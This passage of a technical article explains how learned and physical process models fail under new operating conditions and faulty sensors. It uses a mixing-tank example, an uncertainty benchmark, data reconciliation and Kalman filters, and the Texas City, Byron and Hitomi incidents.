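The guarantee comes from counting places in the combined order. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the statistics. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) interprets this condition as a stable, in-control process.

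If q is 0.6 °C for the tank's decision tree, the interval at a hot flow of 40 is 52.7 ± 0.6 °C. This is about 15 °C too low, but the interval is no wider than usual because the calibration records contain no prediction errors from such flows.

Even without a change in operation, the wrong choice of calibration data can break the guarantee. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested this on simulated jet engines. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, the simplest conformal intervals contained the true value for new engines 96% of the time. When they calibrated on random rows, so that the same engine could appear in both training and calibration, the figure fell to 90% and the intervals became narrower, which made them look more convincing.

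### Twelve methods outside their training data

The main part of Lawal and colleagues' benchmark compares 12 uncertainty methods on seven engineering datasets. For the hardest test, they trained models on one part of the operating range and tested them on another. For example, they trained a power-plant model on the coolest 75% of hours and tested it on the hottest 25%. For two datasets, they instead tested a change of regime, which was a new kind of engine fault in one and the arrival of winter in the other.

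The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged over the datasets. The interval width is a fraction of the target's full range. The quantile forest and NGBoost are tree ensembles that predict a range as well as a central value.

| Method | Random split | Hardest test | Width, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 0.41 |
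| Quantile forest | 93% | 55% | 0.26 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Conformal, with boosted trees | 96% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, with a Gaussian process | 96% | 75% | 0.67 |

On the five datasets that required extrapolation, the intervals contained the true value in an average of only 46% of cases across the 11 methods that always give an interval. The tree-based methods failed for the same reason as in the tank example. On a dataset of simulated buildings, they were trained on glazing of up to 25% and tested on predicting the heating load at 40%. The true average was 25.4 kWh per square metre, but two tree-based methods still predicted 22.8, the value for 25% glazing. The intervals of all the tree-based methods contained the true value in only 2–4% of cases, with or without conformal calibration.

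The Gaussian process did better mainly because its intervals were wide. On a ship's gas turbine, the default kernel's intervals covered every test point, but they were twice as wide as the target's whole range, too wide to be useful. Choosing the kernel by its score on training-region data reduced coverage from 100% to 80% on the turbine but raised it from 8% to 48% on the buildings. Those data contain no information about which kernel will work outside the region.

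The deep ensemble's 95% intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65. An operator could still use them to rank predictions by risk.

Only one of the 12 methods, weighted conformal prediction, could produce no answer when inputs were unfamiliar. It gives more weight to calibration records that resemble the new inputs. When too few do, the interval becomes infinite, which amounts to no answer. This happened 98% of the time on the five extrapolation datasets. The response is sensible, but the plant then needs another source for the estimate. Even the finite intervals were not always reliable. On concrete strength, the method produced about eight per run, and only 67% of them contained the true value.

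### Changes that the inputs do not reveal

The benchmark's winter dataset is the closest to a sensor fault. It comes from a low-cost air-quality device that stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian road. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from the device's readings before December 2004 and tested them on the months after.

At most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the training range on any one input, so a range check would have raised few alarms. But winter weather and ageing had changed how the sensors responded to the gas. From December to March, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained the true value only 69–74% of the time, depending on the month. A conformal method did better, at 86–93%. On held-out hours from before December, all four methods compared had achieved 93–97% coverage, so the earlier validation did not reveal the problem.

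In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) tried to adapt conformal intervals to new conditions using only sensor readings and context such as the weather. On air-quality data, the adapted intervals still contained the true value much less often than intended when the model moved from spring to autumn or from one year to the next.

Detecting such a change requires information from outside the model's inputs. A few reference measurements can reveal it through a loss of coverage, which in the benchmark tended to be largest for the methods whose errors grew most. Checking a physical relation to another sensor can reveal it sooner. In the stuck-meter case, a meter on the tank's outlet would read 22 litres a minute, while the readings of the two inlet meters would add up to only 20.

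## How physical balances hold in new states and expose faulty sensors

The outlet meter exposes the stuck hot-water meter because water does not disappear inside the tank. The laws of conservation of mass and energy hold at every operating point, including ones where the plant has never run, so predictions based on them have fewer sources of error in a new state. These laws also link the readings of different sensors, so engineers can check one reading against the others.

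A physical model can have the first advantage without the second, as the tank's energy balance does when there are only two inlet meters.

### What has to carry over to a new state

Conservation laws alone seldom determine a prediction. Closure relations, such as the fitted one for how fast water drains from a tank, supply quantities that the laws don't determine.

The simulated reactor in Ahang, Charter and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Intelligent Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Condition Monitoring of Industrial Systems*, shows the difference. A chemical enters a stirred tank of volume V at concentration Cᵢ and flow Q, and part of it reacts. Its balance, leaving out noise, is

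dC/dt = (Q/V)(Cᵢ − C) − a k C, with k = k₀ exp(−E/RT).

The term (Q/V)(Cᵢ − C) describes what flows in and out, and it is correct at any flow and concentration. The reaction term is a closure relation, with a rate k that rises with temperature T and a factor a that is 1 for a fresh catalyst and falls as the catalyst decays. A model that keeps a at 1 after the catalyst has decayed will predict the wrong concentration, although its flow term is still correct.

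The mixing tank would need a closure relation if it lost heat to the room. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the loss is equivalent to adding q litres a minute of water at that temperature. Then

T = (80 F1 + 20 F2 + 20 q) / (F1 + F2 + q).

An engineer fits q = 0.5 in normal operation. Later the hot flow rises to 30, and q is now 1 because some insulation has come off. The model predicts 64.4 °C and the true temperature is 63.9 °C, an error of only half a degree even though the heat loss has doubled. The error is small because heat loss is a small part of this balance. The same relative error in a fitted reaction rate can make the prediction far less accurate when that rate determines most of the result.

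### Checking three meters with one equation

Plants often install several sensors for the same quantity, such as the three level sensors on the reactor's pressurizer. Analytical redundancy is the ability to check one sensor against others through an equation that links them. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* calls a measurement redundant if engineers could remove its sensor and still calculate its value from the remaining measurements and equations.

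Neither inlet flow is redundant when the tank has only two meters. With a third meter on the outlet and a constant level, conservation of mass gives

F1 + F2 − F3 = 0,

and any one flow follows from the other two. An equation like this, which contains only measured quantities and known constants, is called a parity relation. Destro, Facco and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid framework for process monitoring*, list parity relations and state estimators, such as the Kalman filter, as the most popular physics-based approaches to monitoring.

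In the stuck-meter case, the true flows are 12, 10 and 22 litres a minute, and the meters read 10, 10 and 22. The check takes three steps.

1. Put the readings into the equation. The residual is 10 + 10 − 22 = −2.
2. Work out how large the residual would normally be. If each meter has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the residual's standard deviation is 0.3 × √3 = 0.52.
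3. Divide the size of the residual by its standard deviation: 2 / 0.52 = 3.85.

A common limit is 2.58, which healthy meters exceed in 1% of checks. They would reach 3.85 in only about one in 8,000 checks, so something is almost certainly wrong. Mass is conserved rather than volume, but the density difference changes this residual by only about 0.06.

The same limit determines how small a fault the check can detect. An error of 1.3 litres a minute, or 13% of the normal inlet flow, reaches the limit only about half the time. Smaller faults will usually go unnoticed in a single check, although averaging over several minutes would help detect them.

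The residual does not show which meter is faulty. It would be −2 if either the hot-water or the cold-water meter read 2 too low, or if the outlet meter read 2 too high.

### Data reconciliation and smearing

Data reconciliation is the smallest weighted adjustment of the measurements that makes them satisfy the balances. According to Greg Stanley and Associates, the field began with a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the standard method. Let y be the readings, Σ the covariance matrix of their random errors, and Cη = d the balances that the true values η must satisfy. The method minimises

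(y − η)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − η)

subject to the balances, and the solution is

η̂ = y − Σ Cᵀ (C Σ Cᵀ)⁻¹ (C y − d).

For the tank, C is the row (1, 1, −1) and d is zero. The three meters are equally precise, so the formula divides the imbalance of 2 equally and moves each reading by 0.67.

| Flow | True value | Reading | Reconciled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 12 | 10 | 10.67 |
| Cold | 10 | 10 | 10.67 |
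| Outlet | 22 | 22 | 21.33 |

The reconciled flows balance, but all three are wrong. Spreading one sensor's error over good measurements is called smearing. Reconciliation removes only a third of the hot-water reading's error and makes the two good readings worse, so the total absolute error rises from 2 to 2.67. The temperature estimate does not improve, because equal hot and cold flows still give 50 °C.

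If every meter were healthy, reconciliation would reduce the random error in each of the tank's flows from 0.30 to 0.24. Greg Stanley and Associates describe an early simulation by Mah, Stanley and Downing of a network with 61 streams, in which reconciliation cut the total absolute error by 42 to 60%. But they warn that an undetected fault can make the reconciled values worse than the raw readings, as it does in the tank. Engineers therefore need to find and remove large errors before they trust the result.

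The weights also matter. If the engineer had assumed a standard deviation of 0.9 for the outlet meter and 0.3 for the others, the formula would have changed the healthy outlet meter's reading by 1.64 and each inlet reading by only 0.18. The test statistic would also have fallen to 2.0, below the usual limit, so the fault would probably have gone undetected.

Real plants do not measure every flow. Tamhane and Mah explain that reconciliation first eliminates the unmeasured quantities from the equations. In a network of pipes, this means merging the two units at either end of an unmeasured pipe and writing one balance around both. Each merger leaves one fewer balance for checking the measurements.

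### Finding the faulty meter

Tamhane and Mah test each meter by dividing its adjustment by that adjustment's standard deviation. This statistic is 3.85 for all three of the tank's meters. Tamhane and Mah prove that two meters always have statistics of the same size if their columns in the matrix C are proportional. The tank's columns are 1, 1 and −1, so no amount of data can identify which meter is faulty with this equation alone.

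The plant needs another equation in which the flows have different coefficients. The energy balance is one:

80 F1 + 20 F2 − T F3 = 0.

It requires the outlet temperature, which the technician measures next. Suppose it is 52.7 °C. The columns are now (1, 80), (1, 20) and (−1, −52.7), and no two of them are proportional.

Combining the mass and energy balances gives three new parity relations, each of which leaves out one meter. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two sides of each relation divided by the gap's standard deviation, assuming the thermometer is exact.

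| Meter left out | Relation | Left side | Right side | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 60 F2 = (80 − T) F3 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Cold | 60 F1 = (T − 20) F3 | 600 | 720 | 5.9 |
| Outlet | (80 − T) F1 = (T − 20) F2 | 273 | 327 | 4.3 |

Only the relation without the hot-water meter holds, so that meter is probably faulty. If the thermometer had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the two large statistics would shrink but stay above 3. A faulty thermometer alone could not explain the readings, because the mass balance also fails and does not include temperature.

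Even with both equations, some causes can't be told apart. A leak upstream of the outlet meter has the same effect on the two balances as an outlet meter that reads low. In this case the outlet reading is too high for the inlets, which rules out a leak.

Separate balances for each chemical can reveal suspect meters that a total mass balance misses, as in an example Tamhane and Mah take from earlier work by Ripps. A process unit has two streams going in and two coming out. With only the total mass balance, all four meters get a test statistic of 0.625, which raises no alarm. Each stream contains three chemicals in known proportions, and a separate balance for each chemical gives statistics of 1.08, 2.73, 2.62 and 0.13, against a limit of 2.49, so the second and third meters look suspect. But leaving out either one makes the remaining readings consistent, so the balances cannot show whether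 one meter is wrong or both. Tamhane and Mah leave that decision to the process engineer.

Their ammonia plant is harder because 13 quantities in its 17 equations are unmeasured, which leaves only four independent checks. The tests detect an error and give the highest statistic, 3.92, to two hydrogen measurements, one in the feed and one after the separator. The coefficients of these two measurements in the four checks are proportional, so the tests cannot tell which one is wrong. Three of the 17 equations require each gas to divide in the same ratio at a pipe junction. Without them, only one check is left, and its statistic of 0.28 is too low to detect the error.

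Balances have also been used to find faults in a working plant. Han, Shah and colleagues applied them to stored data from a pulp and paper company's caustic tanks and correctly identified sensor calibration errors, even though there were few redundant instruments.

### When the level changes

The mass balance so far assumes that the tank's level is constant. If the tank were draining at 2 litres a minute, working meters would also read 10, 10 and 22. Greg Stanley and Associates note that engineers can treat a change in a tank's contents as an additional flow, which a level gauge can measure.

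A Kalman filter makes this comparison continuously. Suppose the tank's base is 1 square metre, so each litre changes the level by 1 millimetre. The level gauge's error has a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, and all the sensors report once a minute. The filter repeats four steps.

1. It predicts the level by adding F1 + F2 − F3 to its last estimate.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the gauge reading. The difference γ is called the innovation.
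3. It corrects the estimate by adding Kγ, where the gain K is between 0 and 1 and depends on how precise the model and the gauge are.
4. It compares γ²/V with a limit, where V is the variance that γ should have if everything is healthy. With several measurements, the statistic is γᵀV⁻¹γ, and the limit comes from the chi-squared distribution.

With these meters, K settles at about 0.16 and the innovation has a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres in normal operation. When the hot-water meter sticks, the model predicts that the level will fall by 2 millimetres a minute, but the gauge shows no fall. Each correction removes 16% of the gap, so the average innovation grows from 2 millimetres after one minute to 7.3 after five, and eventually approaches 12.6. It passes the 99% limit of 8.4 millimetres in the seventh minute.

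One noisy reading can also cross the limit. Destro and colleagues describe a second test that sums the statistic over a period and confirms the fault only if the sum is also too large. To find the cause, engineers usually let the filter adjust a parameter for each possible fault and see which one drifts from its normal value. The number of extra parameters cannot exceed the number of measurements, so finding the cause again depends on having enough instruments.

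The filter's settings can hide a fault. If the engineer assumes that the flow balance is much less precise than it is, K might be 0.5. The estimate then follows the gauge closely, and the innovation from the stuck meter levels off at 4 millimetres, which is less than one standard deviation. Summing the innovations over half an hour would probably still reveal the fault, but a single innovation would not. An error in the physical model can also produce a lasting innovation, which an operator could mistake for a sensor fault.

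### The Texas City refinery explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 as operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. According to the 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), operators had pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any, while the level reading fell.

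| Time | Level reading | Level according to the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of filling on the night shift | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower. It measured the buoyancy of a submerged body, so once the liquid covered that body, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its level. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell. The CSB calculated that a completely submerged transmitter would read 78% at the temperature in the base of the tower, which matches the reading shortly before the accident. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

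The fault was nearly silent because the reading stayed within the instrument's range and the control-room operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startups. A separate alarm that should have confirmed the high level failed to sound, and the sight glass was too dirty to read.

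A balance of the flows contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, a difference of about 105 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tower would have gained more than 260 cubic metres of liquid by 12:42, but the level reading fell.

The outlet flow reading was also wrong, since the CSB concluded that probably nothing was flowing out. This error would have made the balance underestimate the build-up by about a fifth, but the calculated imbalance would still have been much too large to miss.

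Nobody made the calculation in time. The startup procedure did not require it, and the control system showed the incoming and outgoing flows on separate screens. The CSB recommended that the refinery's displays clearly show the material balance for distillation towers. British investigators had made a similar recommendation after a 1994 explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven.

The balance had to be a running total of flow in minus flow out. Shortly after 1 p.m., the outgoing flow overtook the incoming flow and the mass in the tower began to fall, but the liquid was still expanding as it heated up, so its level kept rising until it overflowed. Comparing only the two flows at that moment would have made the danger seem to be passing.

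The level had gone beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, including the one in which the accident happened. No learned model was involved, but a monitor trained on the earlier startups would have had many unreliable level readings among its examples of normal operation.

### Adding a balance check to a learned model

A learned model can also provide analytical redundancy, because it learns correlations between sensor readings. The patent *Method and apparatus for detecting and identifying faulty sensors in a process* describes a controller that uses principal component analysis to find a failed sensor, then controls the process with an estimate instead of the failed reading.

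The disadvantage appears in a new state. Suppose a principal component model of the tank's three flows is fitted to records in which the hot and cold flows were always equal. The table compares its squared prediction error (SPE) with the mass balance. The limits are set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Situation | Readings (hot, cold, outlet) | SPE (limit 0.83) | Size of mass-balance residual (limit 1.34) |
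|---|---|---|---|
| New setting, healthy meters | 12, 8, 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Hot-water meter stuck at 10 | 10, 10, 22 | 1.33 | 2 |

Both checks detect the stuck meter, but the learned one also raises an alarm at the new setting, where nothing is broken. A controller that responded by replacing a reading would discard a correct one. An engineer who uses both checks can distinguish the two cases, because if the learned check raises an alarm while the mass balance holds, the cause is usually a new state. The exceptions are sensor errors that leave the balance intact, such as a hot reading 2 too high with a cold reading 2 too low, or the same scaling error in all three meters.

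The mass balance works just as well for checking the inputs to a learned soft sensor. When the hot-water meter sticks, the operator would see from the residual of 2 that the regression line's estimate can't be trusted. Once the technician's measurement identifies the faulty meter, the plant can replace that meter's reading with F3 − F2, which is 12. The line then gives 53 °C, close to the true 52.7 °C.

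The residuals can also be inputs to a learned fault detector. Greg Stanley and Associates outline designs in which a neural network identifies faults from patterns in balance residuals, reconciliation adjustments or a filter's innovations. Ahang and colleagues tested a related idea on their simulated reactor with 12 faults, seven of which were sensor errors. They fitted three small regressions, with terms modelled on the reactor's balances, to one normal run and used the differences between predicted and measured behaviour as residuals. Combining classifiers trained on these residuals with classifiers trained on current and past readings improved accuracy by 2.9% over the best combination without the residuals. Part of that gain may come from the past readings, and the starting accuracy was already about 96%.

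A balance check on the inputs does not detect extrapolation errors, however. At a hot flow of 40, healthy meters read 40, 10 and 50, and the mass balance holds exactly, but the regression line's prediction is still 27 degrees too high. Catching that error would require checking the prediction itself against the energy balance.

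## How first-principles models fail

Checking a prediction against the energy balance helps only if the balance is right. The tank's balance leaves out the heat that a real tank loses to the room.

### A neglected heat loss

Suppose the tank loses heat at a rate of 0.7 kilowatts. Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so at a total flow of F litres a minute the loss cools the outlet by

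ΔT = (0.7 × 60) / (4.19 F) ≈ 10 / F.

At the usual 20 litres a minute this is 0.5 °C, which is easy to mistake for thermometer error. If both inlet flows drop to 1 litre a minute, it is 5 °C. The energy balance still gives 50 °C, because it depends only on the ratio of the flows. A meter on the outlet wouldn't reveal the problem, because the three meters would read 1, 1 and 2 litres a minute and the mass balance would hold exactly.

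The table adds two learned models trained on the technician's records.

| Model | Total flow 20 | Total flow 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 49.5 °C | 45.0 °C |
| Energy balance without heat loss | 50.0 °C | 50.0 °C |
| Regression line | 49.5 °C | 36.0 °C |
| Decision tree | 49.5 °C | about 46 °C |

The learned models are slightly more accurate at the usual flow because the records include the effect of the heat loss. At the low flow, the line has the largest error, and the tree has the smallest only because the lowest temperature in its records happens to be near the right answer. In a real tank, the heat loss would shrink a little as the water cooled, which would reduce the balance's error to about 4.4 °C, but the examples below keep the loss constant.

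### Parameters that compensate for missing physics

A structural error is a missing or wrong term in a model's equations, rather than a wrong parameter value. Fitting the parameters to measurements can hide it. Suppose the technician keeps measuring 49.5 °C, and an engineer who hasn't thought of heat loss concludes that the hot water arrives at 79 °C instead of 80 °C. The balance then fits the records perfectly, but it also gives 49.5 °C at the low flow, which is 4.5 degrees too high. To fit a measurement there, the engineer would have to assume that the hot water arrives at 70 °C.

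Statisticians describe the problem by writing a measurement as

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where f is the physical model with parameters θ, δ is its structural error and ε is random noise. Ordinary calibration leaves out δ. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) warns that this biases the parameters and can make the predictions far too confident. More data of the same kind won't fix it. According to *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), extra data only increase confidence in a "pseudo-true" value, the one at which the wrong model fits best.

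The bias grows with the amount of missing physics. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) shows this with two models of blood flow. The fuller model, which generated the data, has an extra resistance that the simpler one lacks. As this extra resistance rose from 0.03 to 0.08, the simpler model's estimate of its own resistance moved further from the true value. Adding a discrepancy term, δ, to the simpler model gave reasonable estimates throughout.

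Such a term isn't always enough, though. At a single flow, a heat loss and a cooler hot-water supply have the same effect on the tank, but data from several flows can separate them. *Identifying structural mismatch for optimization models* proposes looking for fitted parameters that change with process conditions, as the hot-water temperature does here, from 79 to 70 °C. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) adds that different parts of the data may give incompatible parameter values, though structural errors are often difficult to spot.

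Refineries rely on this kind of fitting to choose their settings. A real-time optimiser adjusts a physical model until it matches the plant, then uses the model to calculate the most profitable settings. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) points out that the method assumes the model has no structural error, and that a good fit doesn't guarantee a model suitable for optimisation. Methods with stronger guarantees need time-consuming experiments on the plant, and industry hardly uses them.

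### Closure relations outside their range

In *When is gray-box modeling advantageous for virtual flow metering?*, Hotvedt, Grimstad and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a wrong closure relation. They used simulated data to compare models of a production choke, the valve that controls the flow from an oil well. In the simulated valve, each equal step of opening enlarged the flow area by the same percentage. The physical model assumed that the area increased linearly with opening, and calibration could only multiply this area by a constant.

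For example, suppose such a valve's area grows 50-fold between nearly shut and fully open. When the valve is half open, it has 14% of its full area, but the straight line gives 50%. Multiplying the line by 0.28 corrects the error at half open, but the model then gives 28% of the true area when the valve is fully open.

Hotvedt and colleagues trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later data from two situations. In the first, the reservoir's pressure fell and operators gradually opened the valve to keep up production. In the second, the valve stayed fully open while the well produced more and more gas. The table gives the mean absolute error in the flow. For scale, the average flow in the study's general dataset was about 42.

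| Model | Valve gradually opening | Valve fully open, gas rising |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, straight valve curve | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 2.8 | 12.7 |
| Physical, correct valve curve | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With the valve fully open, one constant was enough to correct the area, so the wrong curve added little error. The network had the larger error there because it had to extrapolate to new mixtures of oil and gas. The physical model with the correct curve had the smallest error in both cases, but in a real well an engineer may not know which curve is correct.

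The error of 24.7 comes from a deliberately bad model. Commercial flow meters have further calibration factors that can change the shape of the curve, and Hotvedt and colleagues left these out to create a large mismatch. The failure would have been visible during development, since the model's error on the validation data was already 18.8. It would become silent once the well had no flow measurements to check the model against.

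The level transmitter at Texas City also used a physical relation outside its valid range. It measured the force on a partly submerged body and converted that force to a level (AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon*, 2007). The conversion was no longer valid once the liquid had covered the body, although Archimedes' principle still held.

### Equipment that ages

A model can also become wrong while its equations stay the same. In a heat exchanger, the heat transferred is

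Q = U A ΔT,

where A is the surface area, ΔT the average temperature difference between the two streams and U the heat-transfer coefficient. Fouling, the build-up of deposits, adds a resistance R:

1/U = 1/U₀ + R.

If the clean coefficient U₀ is 1,000 watts per square metre per degree and R is 0.0005, U falls to 667. A model that still uses 1,000 overstates the heat transfer by 50% at the same temperature difference. Catalyst decay lowers a reaction rate in a similar way, as in the simulated reactor of Ahang and colleagues.

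Engineers therefore refit U from time to time. But *Model Discrepancy Learning for Heat Exchanger Networks* notes that they typically attribute the mismatch to one incorrect relation, such as the one for fouling, and other errors can end up in the same parameter. Suppose they calculate Q from the flow and temperature change of the cooling water, and the flow meter reads 20% high. The calculated U is then 800 instead of 667, so the exchanger appears to have lost a fifth of its heat transfer when it has really lost a third. A heat balance with the stream on the other side would reveal the error only if that stream has working meters.

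### Biases that satisfy every equation

Let b be the errors in a plant's sensors and Cη = d the balances that the true values η satisfy. The residuals are then

C(η + b) − d = C b,

plus random noise. If C b is zero, the bias leaves no trace in the residuals, however large it is. Data reconciliation doesn't even smear it over the good measurements, because there is no imbalance to correct. With n sensors and r independent equations, there are n − r independent patterns of bias that the equations cannot detect.

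With three flow meters and one mass balance, the tank has two such patterns, the opposite errors in the inlet meters and the shared scaling error. The shared error could arise if somebody calibrated all three meters against the same bad reference. If they all read 10% high, the temperature estimate would still be right, but the calculated heat carried by the water would be 10% too high.

Nuclear plants use exactly this kind of calculation to find a reactor's power:

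P = m (h_steam − h_water),

leaving out smaller terms. Here m is the flow of feedwater, and the two values of h are the heat content of a kilogram of steam leaving and of water entering. King (2006), in *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, gathered the records of a case at the Byron plant in Illinois. For periods between May 2000 and August 2003, the flow data were too low, so the calculated power was too low as well. The two reactors ran at up to 102.62% and 101.88% of their licensed power. The larger excess is about 94 megawatts of heat, and a flow reading 2.6% too low would be enough to cause it.

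According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), engineers at Byron believed that the newer ultrasonic flow meters were more precise than the older venturi meters, which can foul. They multiplied each venturi reading by a correction factor, the ultrasonic flow divided by the venturi flow. But interference from nearby equipment had distorted some ultrasonic signals. The correction copied that error into the venturi readings and removed the disagreement between the meters that might have exposed it.

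The factor's unusual variation was a warning sign. It normally varies by less than about 0.3%, according to a bulletin from the supplier, Westinghouse, in King's records. At the affected plants, it changed by up to 1% between calibrations and also varied with reactor power. Slides from the operator, Exelon, show that Byron's first unit and its counterpart at Braidwood reached different power levels. Exelon removed the correction in February 2002, then reinstated it after a further evaluation.

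Engineers finally found the discrepancy with a mass balance. They installed another ultrasonic meter on the pipe that supplies all four feedwater lines, and its reading didn't match the sum of the four lines' readings. The NRC rated the safety significance as very low, but found that the operator had missed several opportunities to notice the excess power.

### A filter that absorbs the fault

In the tank's Kalman filter, a stuck hot-water meter produced a lasting gap between the predicted and measured level. Engineers often remove such gaps by letting the filter estimate an extra quantity. Suppose the tank's filter includes an unmeasured inflow w, which starts at zero. Each minute, the filter predicts the level from F1 + F2 − F3 + w, compares the prediction with the gauge, and updates w:

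new w = old w + 0.05 γ,

where γ is again the innovation. The filter also corrects the level by 0.3 γ. Since w keeps changing as long as γ averages above or below zero, it can settle only when the average innovation is zero.

When the hot-water meter sticks 2 litres a minute too low, the average innovation rises to 4.4 millimetres after about five minutes, roughly half the alarm limit, and falls below 1 millimetre by fourteen minutes. A noisy reading might cross the limit in the meantime, but after that the innovations look normal. The level estimate is correct and w has settled at 2 litres a minute, but the temperature calculation still uses the stuck reading of 10 litres a minute and gives 50 °C when the tank is at 52.7 °C.

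The fault is now visible only in w, so an engineer has to set an alarm on w as well. Even then, the meaning of w depends on what the engineer designed it to represent. If the engineer had designed w to represent an error in the outlet meter, the filter would "correct" that healthy meter's reading from 22 to 20.

Larger models can hide faults in the same way. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes tracking simulation, in which a program automatically adjusts a simulator's parameters until its outputs match the plant's. Engineers then assume that the simulator's internal states are also correct. That assumption can be wrong if the parameters have compensated for a biased sensor or missing physics.

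### The loss of the Hitomi satellite

A filter can also wrongly estimate a bias in a healthy sensor. This contributed to the loss of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, in March 2016. The satellite had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*.

According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Hitomi satellite calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from a gyroscope unit. A Kalman filter estimated the unit's bias by comparing the calculated orientation with readings from a star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's orientation from the stars. After a manoeuvre on March 26, the software reset the filter with a high gain so that it would settle quickly, and the bias estimate jumped to 21.7 degrees an hour. Star-tracker readings had soon corrected similar jumps before, but this time the readings stopped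 before they could correct the estimate, and it stayed at that value.

The false bias made the satellite appear to be rotating when it was not. The control system turned it to cancel the apparent motion, so the satellite actually rotated at about 22 degrees an hour while its estimated orientation stayed on target.

The star tracker returned about four minutes later with correct readings. By then the estimate was wrong by about

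21.7 × 4/60 ≈ 1.4 degrees,

and the software rejected any star-tracker reading more than 1 degree from its own estimate. The designers had set this limit to exclude occasional noise. A sun sensor could have revealed the error, but the software didn't use it to determine orientation.

Data received on the ground showed low power and unusual temperatures, so the failure was visible in some measurements. The false bias was only one cause of the satellite's loss. When the wheels that controlled its orientation neared their limit, the satellite switched to thrusters. JAXA concluded that wrong thruster settings then made it spin until its solar panels broke off.

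### What physical models cost

Detailed process simulators typically can't run inside a controller, so modelers deliberately leave out some of the physics. In *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023) call building and implementing accurate nonlinear models a bottleneck for advanced control. Their simplified model of one column left out the energy balance of every stage and still had 108 differential and 27 algebraic equations. The omissions created a structural mismatch with the more detailed simulator they used in place of the plant.

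One of the refinery optimisers in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* has about 100,000 equations but describes only steady operation, so it needs a separate test to decide when the plant is steady. If users set that test's tolerance too loosely, the optimiser can fit its parameters to a plant that is still changing. Kubosawa and colleagues report a similar limit in physical soft sensors, many of which reproduce only ideal steady conditions.

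Someone also has to update a first-principles model as equipment fouls or changes. Hotvedt and colleagues write that learned models commonly cost less to develop and maintain, which helps explain why plants use them despite their problems with extrapolation. But that saving depends on having suitable data. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (2021) says that commercial learned flow meters for oil wells are rare, and attributes this to problems such as too little data and too little variety in it.

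### When both kinds of model fail silently

Both physical and learned models can be wrong without warning when an input is faulty and no other measurement contradicts it. The same can happen when the process enters a state where something missing from the model starts to matter, such as a heat loss neglected in the physical model or the effect of an input that hardly varied in the learned model's training data. Recalibration, such as refitting a heat-transfer coefficient or retraining a network on readings from a drifting sensor, can then make these failures harder to see.

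A physical model makes some errors easier to estimate in advance. An engineer can calculate from 10/F that the error from the tank's heat loss reaches 1 °C at a total flow of 10 litres a minute, and can set an alarm there, but only if they think of the heat loss. The coefficients of the regression line don't contain the information needed to do this.

An engineer who expects a learned model to extrapolate badly may restrict it to hot flows between 8 and 12 litres a minute, the range in its records. A flow of 1 litre a minute would then raise an alarm. The same limit would work just as well for the energy balance, but if the engineer trusts the balance at any flow and leaves the limit out, only the learned model's failure will come with a warning.

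## Learned against physical models on record floods and record weather

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulations or a single plant. River and weather forecasting offer far larger tests, because the archives go back decades and the true value is usually known within days. In both fields, researchers have compared learned and physical models on events more extreme than any in the past data. The physical models do not consistently perform better, and several rankings depend on how the study scores the models.

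### Floods withheld from training

A rainfall–runoff model estimates the flow in a river from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into the river. Hydrologists often divide the flow by the catchment's area to express it in millimetres a day, the same unit as for rain.

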